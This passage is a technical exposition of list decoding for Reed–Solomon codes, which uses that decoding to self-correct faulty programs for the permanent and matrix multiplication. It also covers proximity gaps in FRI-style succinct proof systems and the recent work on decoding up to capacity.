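The argument uses only the fact that two different polynomials agree at few points, so the Johnson bound applies to every error-correcting code with the same distance. For some codes, the bound cannot be improved. Alrabiah, Goyal and Guruswami (2026), in *Combinatorial limitations of list-decoding Reed-Solomon codes*, recall a random construction whose lists become longer than any power of k just past the bound. The question was whether the additional structure of polynomials keeps their lists short beyond it.

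### The furthest any list can reach

The list must get longer as the error rate rises. Suppose several polynomials all agree at d of the points. We can construct them by adding different multiples of the product of the d factors t − tᵢ to a single polynomial. The data can then match their common values at those d points, with the other points divided equally among the polynomials so that the data match each polynomial on its share.

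With 10,000 points and degree 100, three polynomials built this way each match 100 + 3,300 = 3,400 points. A decoder that tolerates 66% wrong values must therefore be able to return three candidates. Ten polynomials each match 1,090 points, so tolerating 89.1% wrong values requires a list of ten. The same construction with two polynomials gives the limit of about one half for a single answer.

Kumar and Ron-Zewi prove the corresponding limit for all codes, which they call the generalised Singleton bound. With a list of at most L candidates, a code can tolerate an error rate of at most about L/(L + 1) · (1 − d/k). As L grows, this limit approaches 1 − d/k, the list-decoding capacity. Above capacity, some data have exponentially many candidates. When d/k = 1/100, the capacity is 99%, but the Guruswami–Sudan algorithm works only up to 90%.

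For more than two decades, researchers could reach capacity efficiently only by changing the code. Guruswami and Rudra's folded Reed–Solomon codes bundle several values of the polynomial into each symbol, and multiplicity codes include the polynomial's derivatives along with its values. Neither change suits a self-corrector very well, because a program that computes f does not usually return derivatives of f, and a bundle of answers counts as wrong if any one is wrong.

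Another approach keeps ordinary values but chooses the points tᵢ at random from a large field. *Deterministic Constructions of Reed-Solomon Codes Beyond the Johnson Bound* (2026) cites a series of papers showing that almost all such choices reach capacity. At a distance ε below capacity, the list has length at most proportional to 1/ε. These results bound the number of candidates but give no efficient way to find them. In March 2026, Kumar and Ron-Zewi described finding explicit points together with an efficient decoder as a major open problem.

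### Fields where the list explodes

Whether polynomials do better than the Johnson bound depends on the field. Besides the integers modulo a prime, there are finite fields whose size is a power of a prime. In the field with 16 elements, 1 + 1 = 0, so adding and subtracting are the same. The polynomial t⁸ + t⁴ + t² + t is zero at eight of the 16 elements, so t⁸ equals t⁴ + t² + t at those eight.

Replacing t by λt, for any nonzero λ, and dividing by λ⁸ gives another polynomial of degree 4 that equals t⁸ at eight elements. The 15 choices of λ give 15 different polynomials. If the data are the values of t⁸, 15 candidates of degree 4 each match exactly half of them. The Johnson bound here is also one half, since √(d/k) = √(4/16). If candidates had to match nine points instead of eight, there could be at most four of them.

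The same construction works in larger fields of this kind. In the field with 1,024 elements, 1,023 candidates of degree 256 each agree with t⁵¹² at half of the points. Alrabiah and colleagues use this example to introduce a method that Ben-Sasson, Kopparty and Radhakrishnan published in 2010. The eight elements where t⁸ + t⁴ + t² + t is zero form a set that is closed under addition. Any such set is the set of roots of a polynomial with very few terms, whose exponents are all powers of two. These polynomials have so few high-degree coefficients that many of them share the same ones. The values of the shared high-degree part are then data that many low-degree polynomials match.

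The 2010 paper obtained lists longer than any power of k only when d/k tends to zero. Alrabiah and colleagues obtained them for fixed values of d/k, including one quarter. When the field size is a power of 16 and the degree is about a quarter of the field size, the lists outgrow every power of k at error rates just above one half. No decoder can output these lists in polynomial time, because they are too long to write down. For these fields and degrees, the Guruswami–Sudan algorithm is essentially the best possible.

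### Prime fields up to capacity

For arithmetic modulo a large prime, the answer is the opposite. *Algorithmic List Decoding of Reed-Solomon Codes up to Capacity* (Brakensiek, Chen and colleagues, September 2026) gives a deterministic polynomial-time decoder that approaches capacity for every fixed ratio d/k and every choice of points. At d/k = 1/100, the decoder handles any fixed error rate below 99% once there are enough points.

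Their algorithm keeps Sudan's plan of fitting a Q and then extracting the candidates. The difference is that Q has extra variables, which stand for the derivatives of p. The decoder receives no values for these derivatives, but they are not independent of the data. If p passes through (tᵢ, yᵢ), Taylor's formula gives

p(tᵢ + T) = yᵢ + T·p′(tᵢ + T) + terms divisible by T².

The Guruswami–Sudan algorithm uses only the fact that p(tᵢ + T) − yᵢ is divisible by T. Once the derivative accounts for the first-order term, the remaining unknown part is divisible by T², so fewer equations are enough to make Q(t, p(t), p′(t)) vanish r times. Each further derivative reduces the unknown part again.

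In *Reed-Solomon Codes at Capacity*, Harsha, Kumar and Saptharishi (2026) show that a single derivative passes the Johnson bound when d/k is small. The derivative lowers the number of matches needed from about √(dk) towards √(dk/2). For degree 100 and a million points, their formula gives about 8,300 matches instead of 10,000. With enough derivatives, slightly more than d matches suffice.

The extraction step also changes. The decoder now has an equation relating p to its own derivatives, rather than a factor y − p(t), and it lists all the low-degree solutions with a method Kopparty developed for multiplicity codes. That method requires the field's characteristic to be larger than the degree. The characteristic is the smallest number of 1s that sum to 0, so it is q for the integers modulo a prime q but only 2 for the field with 16 elements. When the characteristic is small, differentiation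 loses too much information about the polynomial. For example, the derivative of t⁴ + t² + t is 4t³ + 2t + 1, which is just 1 if 1 + 1 = 0.

The idea came from the Proximity Prize, a public competition that the Ethereum Foundation started to settle questions about Reed–Solomon codes that matter for cryptographic proofs. One participant proved a bound on the list for 262,144 points and d/k = 1/2 that holds for about ten more wrong values than the Johnson bound allows. Brakensiek and colleagues worked out why the proof succeeded and extended it with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol.

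Their first version covered only small values of d/k, and a short reduction by Alrabiah, Goyal and Guruswami extended it to the rest. The decoder's list could still grow with the field size. Jeronimo (2026) removed that dependence in *Algorithmic List Decoding at Capacity and Optimal Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes*, so that at any fixed distance below capacity the list size is at most polynomial in the number of points.

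Researchers had conjectured that over prime fields the list would stay below a constant, as it does for random points. Alrabiah and colleagues disproved this too. Modulo 11, the values of t⁵ are 1 at the five nonzero squares, −1 at the other five nonzero numbers, and 0 at 0. Their construction gives 11 polynomials of degree at most 3, including the constant 1, that each match five of these 11 values. For infinitely many larger primes q, it gives at least q candidates of degree about q/3 that each match nearly half of the data. This means an error rate of about 50%, which is between the Johnson bound of 42% and the capacity of 67%. In a companion paper, they report that a careful choice of points in certain non-prime fields reaches capacity with lists as short as possible.

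The new decoders are not yet practical. For d/k = 1/100 and candidates that match 2% of the points, the parameters that Harsha and colleagues choose require about four billion derivatives, and the running time is the field size raised to a power that grows with the number of derivatives. Jeronimo also does not claim practical running times close to capacity. A corrector that queries 10,000 points of a line for a polynomial of degree 100 can use the Guruswami–Sudan algorithm when up to 90% of the values are wrong, but the capacity theorems apply only with far more points.

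## How can one trusted value pick the right program from a list?

List decoding along a line through x produces a few one-variable polynomials, each of which gives a possible value for f(x). With the permanent program that has a sign error, nearly every line through a matrix x yields two candidates, so the user learns that the answer is either the permanent of x or its determinant. Decoding at another matrix also gives two values, but the user can't tell which of them goes with which value at the first. Sorting each pair by size doesn't help, because the permanent is sometimes the larger value and sometimes the smaller. For a thousand matrices, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to take one value from each pair, and the user wants the one that gives the permanent every time.

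A local list decoder returns a short list of programs, one of which computes f on every input. *Pseudorandom generators without the XOR Lemma* (Sudan, Trevisan and Vadhan, 2001) builds one by making every line pass through the same point.

### One program for each guess

Here r is a fixed point, not the direction of a line as before. The construction is as follows:

1. Draw r once, uniformly at random from all inputs, and keep it.
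2. For each field element v, define a program M_v. Given x, it queries P along the line through r and x, whose points are (1 − t)·r + t·x. The line is at r when t = 0 and at x when t = 1.
3. M_v list-decodes the answers, which gives every polynomial h of degree at most d that matches a large enough share of them.
4. If exactly one of these polynomials has h(0) = v, M_v returns h(1). Otherwise it returns nothing.

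On every such line, f becomes a polynomial whose value at t = 0 is f(r), whatever x is. The program with v = f(r) therefore consistently picks out f across these lines. Kumar and Ron-Zewi call v the advice.

Take 2 × 2 matrices modulo 101, and let P return the determinant on 60% of them and the permanent on the rest. Let r have rows (2, 1) and (5, 3), so its permanent is 11 and its determinant is 1. If x has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the matrix at t has rows (2 − t, 1 + t) and (5 − 2t, 3 + t). The decoder finds two candidates:

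- the permanent along the line, 11 + 2t − 3t²
- the determinant along the line, 1 − 4t + t²

Any other degree-2 polynomial matches at most four of the 101 answers. M₁₁ keeps the candidate that is 11 at t = 0 and returns its value at t = 1, which is 10, the permanent of x. M₁ returns −2, the determinant of x. The other 99 programs return nothing.

For the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), the candidates are 11 − 16t + 6t² and 1 − 8t + 6t². M₁₁ again returns the permanent, 1.

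### Why the right guess works on most inputs

Let α be the fraction of inputs on which P agrees with f, and let the decoder keep every polynomial that agrees with P on at least an α/2 fraction of the line's points. The program with v = f(r) can fail at x in two ways.

P may agree with f on less than half the expected fraction of the line's points. When r and x are both random, the points of the line are pairwise independent, so Chebyshev's inequality applies as it did for curves. The fraction of points where P and f agree has mean α and variance at most α/q, so it falls below α/2 with probability at most 4/(αq).

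The other danger is that a rival on the list has the same value at r as f does. The list depends only on the line, not on where r lies on it, so we can treat r as chosen at random from the line's q points after the line is decoded. Each rival equals f at no more than d of those points, so it matches f at r with probability at most d/q.

With d = 100, α = 40%, and the integers modulo the prime 1,000,003 (so q is about 10⁶), the first failure has probability about 0.001%. Fewer than ten polynomials can match 20% of a line, so there are at most eight rivals, and the second failure has probability at most 0.08%. By Markov's inequality, for at least 98% of choices of r, the program with v = f(r) is wrong on at most one sixteenth of inputs.

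An ordinary self-corrector can repair that many errors. The line corrector with 3d queries tolerates an error rate of 1/12, so it can query M_v instead of P and return f(x) at every x with high probability. The program on the final list is this corrector with M_v as its subroutine.

Correcting a program P takes many more calls to P when the error rate is above one half. M_v can query a random sample of the million points on a line, but the sample must contain more than 20,000 points to meet the condition that Sudan and colleagues place on the decoder. At an error rate of 60%, one round of the corrector calls M_v 300 times and therefore calls P over six million times. One round of the curve corrector, which works at an error rate of 40%, calls P 2,010 times.

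### How much agreement the method needs

The theorem requires the agreement α to exceed c·√(d/q) for some constant c. The proof works with c = 23, and the paper states that the method can reach any constant above √2 when d/q is small enough. For degree 100 and a million field elements, √(d/q) is 1%. The proof as written therefore covers programs that are right on more than 23% of inputs, and a sharper analysis would lower that threshold to close to 1.4%.

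Sudan and colleagues avoid trying all q values of v by drawing another random point y, list-decoding along the line through r and y, and using only the values that the candidates take at r. In the 2 × 2 example, this leaves the guesses 11 and 1. They repeat the procedure with about log(1/α) fresh choices of r to find every polynomial that agrees with P on a fraction α of inputs. Finally, they compare each program with P on random inputs and discard those that agree with it too rarely. The remaining list has length proportional to 1/α.

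Kumar and Ron-Zewi explain why a single value stops working near √(2d/q), before the Johnson bound. At that point the list on a line may contain q/d candidates, and the bound on the chance that a wrong one shares f's value at r reaches 100%. They fix this by adding derivatives of f at r to the advice. If two polynomials share a value and their first s − 1 derivatives at a point, their difference has a root there that counts s times, so two different polynomials can do this on at most a fraction d/(sq) of a line. With enough derivatives, the method works up to the Johnson bound.

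Beyond that bound, one value can be too little information to identify the right candidate, even in principle. Alrabiah and colleagues prove that for infinitely many primes q, some data have roughly q²/4 one-variable candidates at an error rate a constant distance below capacity. A field element has only q possible values, so at any given point, many of those candidates must have the same value.

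### A random point separates a short list

The same counting applies to any short list of polynomials in m variables, however someone obtained it. Among L different candidates there are L(L − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair agrees at a random point with probability at most d/q. All L candidates therefore take different values there, except with probability at most

L(L − 1)d/(2q).

With L = 10, d = 100 and q about 10⁶, this is 45 · 100/10⁶, or 0.45%. Anyone who knows the value of f at that point can keep the candidate that matches and discard the other nine. Only the nine pairs that include f matter for this choice, so the chance of a tie is at most 0.09%.

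One point may not be enough in a smaller field. With 10,007 elements, the bound on the chance that some pair among ten candidates agrees at a random point is 45%. Using two independent random points lowers the bound to 0.45%, because a pair must then agree at both.

The guarantee depends on the point being random, and the instances whose answers people already know are seldom random. Triangular matrices, for example, are an obvious choice for testing a permanent program because their permanent is the product of the diagonal entries, but their determinant is the same product. A million triangular matrices would therefore not distinguish a program for the permanent from one for the determinant, while a single random matrix almost certainly would.

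A user who already has the list can run all the candidates on random inputs without using any trusted values, and will soon find an input on which they all give different outputs. The user then needs the true value only for that input.

The trusted value may itself be wrong. In a field of a million elements, a random error matches one of nine rival candidates only about once in 100,000 cases. In the remaining cases it matches no candidate, and the user notices. But if the value comes from a reference program with the same sign error, it matches the determinant, and the user selects that instead.

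### Where trusted values come from

In complexity theory, the trusted value can be part of the circuit. A circuit handles inputs of one fixed size, and a proof about circuits only needs a suitable one to exist, so the circuit can contain r and f(r) as constants even without a method for finding f(r). If a small circuit computes f on a fraction α of inputs, then a somewhat larger circuit computes it on all of them. It follows that if every small circuit fails on at least one input, every somewhat smaller circuit fails on almost all inputs.

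Sudan and colleagues used this to simplify the proof of a theorem by Impagliazzo and Wigderson. The theorem says that if some problem solvable in exponential time needs circuits of exponential size, then every efficient randomised algorithm for a yes-or-no problem has an efficient deterministic counterpart. The earlier proof encoded the hard problem as a polynomial, which made it hard on a small share of inputs, and then applied two further constructions to make it hard on nearly half. They used list decoding to show that the polynomial was already hard enough without those constructions.

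A user can solve a few random instances without P, using a slow method. Ryser's formula, a standard exact method for permanents, takes about n·2ⁿ steps. For a 30 × 30 matrix that is about 3 · 10¹⁰ steps, which a computer can do in minutes, and the user can then use this one result to pick a program for all other 30 × 30 matrices. A 100 × 100 matrix would take about 10³² steps, so the user would need another source of trust, such as the permanent's own structure.

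### Spot checks and low-degree tests

Trusted values at random inputs can also be used to estimate P's error rate. If P is wrong on 240 of 400 random inputs, its error rate is about 60%, give or take five percentage points. Measuring the rate this precisely takes hundreds of trusted values, while selecting a program from a list takes one.

A corrector with a higher tolerance needs fewer checks. Suppose the user accepts P only if it answers every check correctly, and wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a program whose error rate exceeds the corrector's tolerance. At degree 100, the interpolating line corrector tolerates an error rate of 1/303, so it needs 907 checks. The line corrector that tolerates 1/12 needs 35, and the curve corrector that tolerates 40% needs six.

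Checking the corrected program is also better than checking P itself. A program that is wrong on 1% of inputs passes a single random check 99% of the time. But a corrector that computes the wrong polynomial is wrong almost everywhere, so with degree 100 and 10,007 field elements, one trusted value at a random matrix reveals the error with probability about 99%.

A low-degree test needs no trusted values. It picks a random line, queries P at d + 2 points on it, and checks whether a single polynomial of degree at most d fits all the answers. Trevisan describes tests of this kind as fast error detection, and notes that a self-tester may accept a program that makes few mistakes. A low-degree test only checks whether P is near some low-degree polynomial, so a program that returns the determinant of every matrix passes every time.

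### A committed value in place of a trusted one

Succinct proof systems use a random point when the verifier has no trusted value. A prover convinces the verifier that it ran a long computation correctly, and the verifier does far less work than rerunning the computation would take. The prover encodes the run as low-degree polynomials and commits to a table of each polynomial's values at k points, called the domain. The verifier reads a few entries to check that each table is close to a polynomial of degree at most d.

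At high error rates, one table can be close to several polynomials, which Ben-Sasson, Goldberg and colleagues (2019) call pretenders in *DEEP-FRI*. A dishonest prover could use whichever pretender suits the verifier's next question. To prevent this, *DEEP-FRI* has the verifier pick a random point z from a larger set outside the domain and ask for the polynomial's value there. If the list of pretenders is short, any answer almost certainly fits at most one of them. The answer doesn't have to be correct, because its purpose is to tie the prover to one polynomial, which the rest of the protocol then tests.

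The verifier checks an answer by division. The prover's claim that p(z) = a is true exactly when p(t) − a is divisible by t − z. For p(t) = t² and z = 3, the claim a = 9 gives (t² − 9)/(t − 3) = t + 3. The claim a = 10 leaves a remainder of −1, so the quotient is not a polynomial. The verifier can compute any entry of the quotient's table from the original table, because z lies outside the domain and so t − z is never zero there. It then tests the new table for low degree.

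The underlying test, FRI, works by repeated halving. Every polynomial splits into its even and odd powers, p(t) = p₀(t²) + t·p₁(t²), where p₀ and p₁ have about half the degree. The verifier draws a random ζ, and the prover commits to a table for p₀ + ζ·p₁ with half as many entries. After enough rounds, the remaining polynomial is simple enough to check directly. The test is sound only if two bad tables rarely combine into a good one.

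Ben-Sasson and colleagues found an example in which two bad tables combine into a better one. Each table differs from every low-degree polynomial on at least three quarters of the points, but for every nonzero ζ, their combination differs from some low-degree polynomial on only half of them. The example has d/k = 1/8, a field in which 1 + 1 = 0, and a domain that includes the whole field.

The example shows that their analysis of the plain test could not be improved in general. With the outside point, they could prove more. The table gives, for d/k = 1/8, the error rate up to which each analysis applies. At that rate, one query exposes a bad table with a probability about equal to the error rate, which determines how many queries bring the chance of missing it down to 2⁻¹²⁸:

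| Analysis | Error rate covered | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2019 | 40.5% | 171 |
| 2019, without the outside point | 50% | 128 |
| 2019, with the outside point | 64.6% (the Johnson bound) | 86 |
| If lists stay short up to capacity | 87.5% | 43 |

### Which error rates a proof system can rely on

FRI needs a property called a proximity gap: either all tables in a family, such as a line, are close to low-degree polynomials, or most of them are far (Goyal and Guruswami, 2025, *Optimal Proximity Gaps for Subspace-Design Codes and (Random) Reed-Solomon Codes*). According to Harsha and colleagues, the original proofs used Berlekamp–Welch decoding to reach the unique-decoding radius and the Guruswami–Sudan algorithm to reach the Johnson bound. These proofs allow some exceptional values of ζ, so they are useful only when the field is much larger than the domain. The 2019 example does not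 contradict them because its domain is the whole field.

System designers have often assumed more than this. According to the Ethereum Foundation's *better codes challenge* (2026), nearly all hash-based proof systems in production rely on proximity gaps, and they have the full 128 bits of security only if unproved conjectures are true. The most optimistic conjecture was that proximity gaps hold up to capacity, an error rate of 1 − d/k.

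That conjecture was disproved in late 2025. Chai and Fan (2026), in *Action–Orbit FRI Soundness Above the Johnson Radius*, credit the disproof to Crites and Stewart, to Diamond and Gruen, and to Ben-Sasson, Carmon and colleagues (2025), in *On Proximity Gaps for Reed–Solomon Codes*. The conjecture also fails over prime fields. Kambiré (2026), in *Proximity Gaps Conjecture Fails Near Capacity over Prime Fields*, worked out a sketch by Krachun and Kazanin in which the gap fails at a distance from capacity proportional to 1/log k.

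This distance shrinks as the domain grows, so the failure left open whether the gap holds at a fixed distance below capacity. In September 2026, Jeronimo proved that it does, for every domain in a prime field that is large enough. The proof covers a stronger property, mutual correlated agreement, which the later proof system WHIR introduced. For all but at most k^C values of ζ, if the combination of two tables is close to a low-degree polynomial, then both tables are low-degree on exactly the points where the combination matches that polynomial, where C depends only on the distance from capacity. Harsha and colleagues give a version for correlated agreement that holds in any field whose characteristic exceeds the degree.

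In fields of small characteristic, the value at the outside point z may not single out one pretender just past the Johnson bound. The lists of Alrabiah and colleagues grow faster than any power of k there, so a field whose size is a fixed power of k has too few elements to give each pretender a different value at z.

The new theorem does not yet justify fewer queries in a deployed system. A random ζ is exceptional with probability at most kᶜ/q. For a domain of 2²⁰ points and a field of 2²⁵⁶ elements, this is below 2⁻¹²⁸ only if C is less than 6.4. Jeronimo does not claim practical constants, and the exponent in the first capacity bound on list size grows doubly exponentially as the distance from capacity shrinks. *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement* (Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi, 2026) sets out the questions behind the Proximity Prize, and Jeronimo notes that the theorem does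 not determine the largest safe error rate. For d/k = 1/8, a proven guarantee at practical field sizes therefore requires planning for an error rate near 64.6% and about 86 queries, twice as many as would suffice under the capacity conjecture.

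## When can a problem's own structure pick out the right candidate?

Nobody can directly compute the permanent of a random 100 × 100 matrix to get a trusted value. But a matrix's permanent can be written in terms of the permanents of smaller matrices, down to single numbers, which are their own permanents. A procedure can use this relationship to produce its own trusted values and discard the false candidates on a list. Matrix multiplication doesn't need a list, because we can quickly check whether a product is correct.

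### From large permanents to small ones

The permanent of an n × n matrix M is a weighted sum of n smaller permanents:

per(M) = M[1, 1] · per(M₁) + M[1, 2] · per(M₂) + … + M[1, n] · per(Mₙ),

where Mⱼ is M without its first row and its j-th column. If M has rows (1, 1, 2), (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), the three smaller matrices have permanents 27, 18 and 13, so per(M) = 27 + 18 + 2 · 13 = 71.

Applying the formula repeatedly until only single entries remain would take about n! steps, because each matrix splits into several others. In *Lecture 16*, Sudan, Redlich and Saraf (2007) explain how to follow just one matrix of each size. They draw a curve C(t) that passes through M₁, …, Mₙ at t = 1, …, n. Along this curve the permanent is a polynomial h(t) of degree less than n², and the values h(1), …, h(n) give per(M). They check a proposed h by choosing a random t₀ and finding the permanent of the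 single matrix C(t₀), which has size n − 1. Repeating this step gives one matrix of size n − 2, and eventually a single entry.

This is how the interactive proof of Lund and colleagues works. A powerful but untrusted prover proposes h at every size, and a verifier with little computing power checks that h(1), …, h(n) add up to the claimed value of per(M). If that value is false, any h that passes this check must be wrong. A wrong h agrees with the right one at fewer than n² values of t₀, so the prover almost always has to defend another false claim about a smaller matrix. At size 1 the verifier can see that the claim is false. The verifier accepts a false initial claim with probability at most n³/q, which is 1% for n = 100 and a field of 10⁸ elements.

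### A faulty program instead of a prover

Cai, Pavan and Sivakumar combined this proof with Sudan's list decoder in 1999. A program P that is right on only a small fraction α of matrices can then take the prover's place. One version of the procedure, for a program that is right on at least a fraction α of the matrices of every size up to n, is as follows:

1. Draw two random matrices R₁ and R₂ of size n − 1. Let C₀(t) be the curve of degree at most n − 1 through M₁, …, Mₙ, and set C(t) = C₀(t) + (t − 1)(t − 2)…(t − n) · (R₁ + t·R₂).
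2. Query P at k points of this curve, with t different from 1, …, n. List-decode the answers, keeping every polynomial of degree at most n² − 1 that matches at least a fraction α/2 of them.
3. Find a t₀ at which all the candidates have different values.
4. Compute the permanent of C(t₀) by the same procedure, one size down. Keep the candidate that has this value at t₀.
5. Put that candidate's values at t = 1, …, n into the expansion formula to get per(M).

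The product (t − 1)…(t − n) is zero at t = 1, …, n, so the curve still passes through the smaller matrices. At other values of t, R₁ + t·R₂ makes the points pairwise independent, as on the random curves used earlier for self-correction. P therefore answers close to a fraction α of the queries correctly, and the true polynomial is almost surely on the list.

Take the 3 × 3 matrix above, modulo 101, and let P return the determinant on 60% of 2 × 2 matrices and the permanent on the rest. The list on a typical curve then has two candidates. Suppose the curve passes through the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) at t₀, where one candidate is 10 and the other is −2. The expansion formula for the permanent has a plus sign where the determinant has a minus, so it gives 1 · 4 + 2 · 3 = 10, and the first candidate is the permanent. Its values at t = 1, 2 and 3 are 27, 18 and 13, which give 71.

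For n = 100 and α = 10%, Sudan's original decoder needs about eight million queries on the largest curve, so a field of ten million elements is big enough. All the curves together take about 270 million calls to P, and the chance that the true polynomial is missing from any of the lists is about 2%.

If a fast program, possibly randomised, computes the permanent on an inverse-polynomial fraction of matrices (at least 1/nᶜ of them for some constant c), then a fast randomised algorithm computes it on every matrix. Ghasemi and colleagues list this as the last in a series of improvements over large fields, after results that tolerated errors on a constant fraction of matrices and then on nearly half. So if the permanent is hard in the worst case, every fast program fails on almost all matrices.

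The field has to be polynomially larger than 1/α. This condition excludes programs that succeed by luck, since a program that always returns 0 is right on about one matrix in q. It also leaves open the question about a fixed modulus such as 3. The result can't be improved much if the procedure can only run P and look at its answers. If P were right on only one matrix in 2ⁿ, a polynomial number of random queries would almost certainly return no correct answers.

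### A list is as hard as the answer

Decoding along a line through x gives a few possible values for per(x). *A note on enumerative counting* (Cai and Hemaspaandra, 1991) shows that if a fast procedure could return, for every matrix, a short list containing the permanent, then the permanent itself would be easy to compute.

Suppose the procedure returns ten values for every matrix, always including the right one. Running it at k points of the curve through the smaller matrices gives 10k pairs (t, y), and the true polynomial passes through at least k of them. Sudan's decoder accepts several values of y at the same t, so it can find every polynomial that passes through k of the pairs. The procedure then continues from step 3 above. For a 30 × 30 matrix, about 17,000 points are enough. The curve needs no random part here, because the list contains the right value for every matrix.

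Feige and Lund's *On the hardness of computing the permanent of random matrices* covers success rates much smaller than an inverse polynomial when the prime modulus is very large, but its conclusion is weaker. If a fast program had such a success rate, the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes above NP, would collapse to its lowest levels. Most researchers think this doesn't happen, but a collapse would not by itself provide a fast algorithm for the permanent. Ghasemi and colleagues therefore describe the result as average-case hardness under a stronger assumption.

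### When the modulus is random too

These results fix one prime and let only the matrix vary. A program could also work for some primes and be useless for others. In *Chinese Remaindering with Errors*, Goldreich, Ron and Sudan (1998) considered a program that takes a random s × s matrix with entries of 2s bits and a random prime of at most s bits, and returns the permanent modulo that prime. They proved that if a fast program is correct on an inverse-polynomial fraction of such pairs, then a fast randomised algorithm computes every permanent.

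Their procedure first finds the permanent as an ordinary integer, from its remainders modulo many random primes. By the Chinese remainder theorem, the remainders of an integer modulo several primes determine the integer if it is below the product of those primes. Extra primes make it possible to correct wrong remainders. For example, the number 23 has remainders 3, 2, 1 and 10 modulo 5, 7, 11 and 13. If the third remainder is wrongly given as 5, 23 still matches the other three. Any other number below 35 shares at most one remainder with 23, because the product of any two of these primes is at least 35. It can therefore match at most two of the given remainders, one correct and one wrong. The remainders behave like the values of a polynomial, with the size of the integer in place of the degree.

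The list decoder also works with remainders. Let r be the number that has all the received remainders, right and wrong, and let N be the product of all the primes. The decoder finds a polynomial with small integer coefficients, not all zero, whose value at r is divisible by N. If a candidate m matches enough of the remainders, the polynomial's value at m is divisible by the product of the matching primes but smaller than that product in absolute value. The value must be zero, so every such candidate is a root of the polynomial.

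The procedure obtains each remainder by querying the program along a random line modulo that prime, list-decoding the answers, and picking one candidate at random. If the program is right on a fraction α of pairs, this gives the right remainder for a share of the primes proportional to α⁴. The second decoder can then produce a list of at most about 1/α⁴ integers that includes the permanent, and the expansion into smaller matrices can identify which one it is.

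### Testing a program without correcting it

The expansion formula can also be used to test whether a program computes the permanent at all. *Testing Permanent Oracles* (Arora, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2012) describes the standard test over finite fields, which takes one program for each matrix size. It applies a self-corrector to each program and checks on random matrices that the corrected values satisfy the formula from one size to the next. The test accepts if every program is right on 90% of matrices, and rejects if any of them is wrong on more than 30%. A low-degree test accepts a program that returns determinants, but this one rejects it at size 2, where the formula has a plus sign and the determinant has a minus sign.

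Arora and colleagues wanted a test for programs that only approximate the permanent of random complex matrices, a problem that arises in quantum computing. Self-correction fails for such programs because interpolation magnifies small errors exponentially as the degree grows. They showed that the test needs only the expansion formula. The test cannot repair the program, however, so a user can learn that the program is accurate on most matrices but still has no way to get the permanent of a particular one.

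### Recognising a correct product

Unlike a claimed permanent, a claimed product of two n × n matrices A and B has a quick check, which Freivalds found in the 1970s. It tests whether a proposed matrix D equals AB by comparing Dw with A(Bw) for a random vector w. This takes three matrix-vector multiplications, or about 3n² steps. Computing AB takes longer. According to Couteau and colleagues, the best published method takes just under n^2.372 steps. A 2026 preprint by OpenAI gives an exponent of 2.25 for complex numbers, and a later preprint gives the same exponent over every field.

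Modulo 7, let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (2, 1) and (5, 3). Then AB has rows (5, 0) and (5, 1). Suppose a program instead returns a matrix D with rows (5, 0) and (5, 2). We can check D by comparing A(Bw) with Dw for a random vector w. With w = (1, 1), A(Bw) is (5, 6) but Dw is (5, 0), so D fails. D passes only when the second entry of w is 0, which happens with probability 1/7. In general, modulo a prime q, a wrong matrix passes with probability at most 1/q, because at least one row of AB − D is nonzero, and the product of that row with a random vector is zero with probability exactly 1/q. Modulo 2, twenty independent checks reduce the chance of accepting a wrong product to less than one in a million.

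A correct answer is now useful even if P rarely gives one, since the procedure can keep running P until an answer passes. Repeating the same input may not help, because P may always fail on it. The classical way to randomise the input uses random matrices X and Y:

AB = (A + X)(B + Y) − (A + X)Y − X(B + Y) + XY.

Each of the four products on the right-hand side has a uniformly random pair of inputs. If P is correct on more than three quarters of pairs, all four answers are correct with positive probability, and the check shows when this has happened.

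This can fail completely when P is correct on exactly three quarters of input pairs. Suppose P works modulo 2 and is wrong exactly when the top-left entries of both inputs are 0, which is one pair in four. If A and B both have a 1 in that position, then for any X and Y, exactly one of the four pairs has two zeros there, so one of the four answers is always wrong.

### Moving to nearby inputs

Couteau and colleagues get past this obstacle by computing each random product reliably before combining the four. Starting from a random pair (A, B), their procedure changes each matrix slightly and runs P on the new pair. The change to A is a rank-one matrix uvᵀ, whose entry in row i and column j is uᵢ·vⱼ, for random vectors u and v. The change to B has the same form, with fresh vectors u′ and v′. The new product differs from AB by

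(Au′)v′ᵀ + u(vᵀB) + (vᵀu′) · uv′ᵀ,

which takes only about n² steps to compute. Subtracting this difference from P's answer gives a candidate for AB, and the Freivalds check accepts or rejects it. The procedure then changes the matrices again, keeping a running total of the differences.

In the example modulo 7, take u = (1, 0) and v = (1, 1), and leave B unchanged. The first row of A becomes (2, 3), and the difference between the new product and AB has rows (0, 4) and (0, 0). If P correctly returns rows (5, 4) and (5, 1) for the new pair, subtracting the difference gives AB.

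Successive pairs are not independent, but the procedure is unlikely to stay for long among inputs on which P fails. Each step adds u₁v₁ to the top-left entry of A. Unless u₁ is 0, which happens with probability 1/q, the new entry is uniformly random regardless of its previous value. The same holds for any fixed weighted sum of the entries, except with probability at most 1/q. Couteau and colleagues use Fourier analysis to break an arbitrary pattern of successes and failures into such sums. From a random starting pair, t runs of P all fail with probability at most exp(−α(t − 1)/2), where α is P's success rate.

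If P is right on 1% of pairs, 923 runs produce a correct answer with probability at least 99%. Allowing for the small chance of errors in the checking, the procedure multiplies a random pair correctly at least 97% of the time. The four-product formula extends this to every pair, using about 3,700 runs of P and succeeding with probability at least 88%. A majority vote over several rounds can raise that probability further. If P takes time T, the total running time is proportional to (T + n²)/α, as mentioned earlier.

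Earlier methods also worked at low success rates but were slower. *Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions via Additive Combinatorics* (2022) covers every success rate over prime fields, but its running time grows faster than any fixed power of 1/α when q is at most 2/α. In 2023, Hirahara and Shimizu reduced the overhead to 1/α times log²(1/α) · log log(1/α), and this logarithmic factor is about 30 at α = 1%. Their method computes the product block by block, whereas with rank-one changes every correct answer gives the whole product.

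### Answers that are never entirely right

A program may also get some entries of the product right every time but never all of them, in which case the Freivalds check rejects every answer. Gola (2024), in *Matrix Multiplication Reductions*, notes that standard self-correction still works if the program gets a large share of the entries right, such as more than 90%. The formula with X and Y adds up four answers, so an entry of the result is right more than half the time if each answer is wrong there with probability below 1/8. This is why the earlier method needed agreement above 7/8. Gola also handled agreement of only 51% modulo 2, for programs whose errors all go in one direction.

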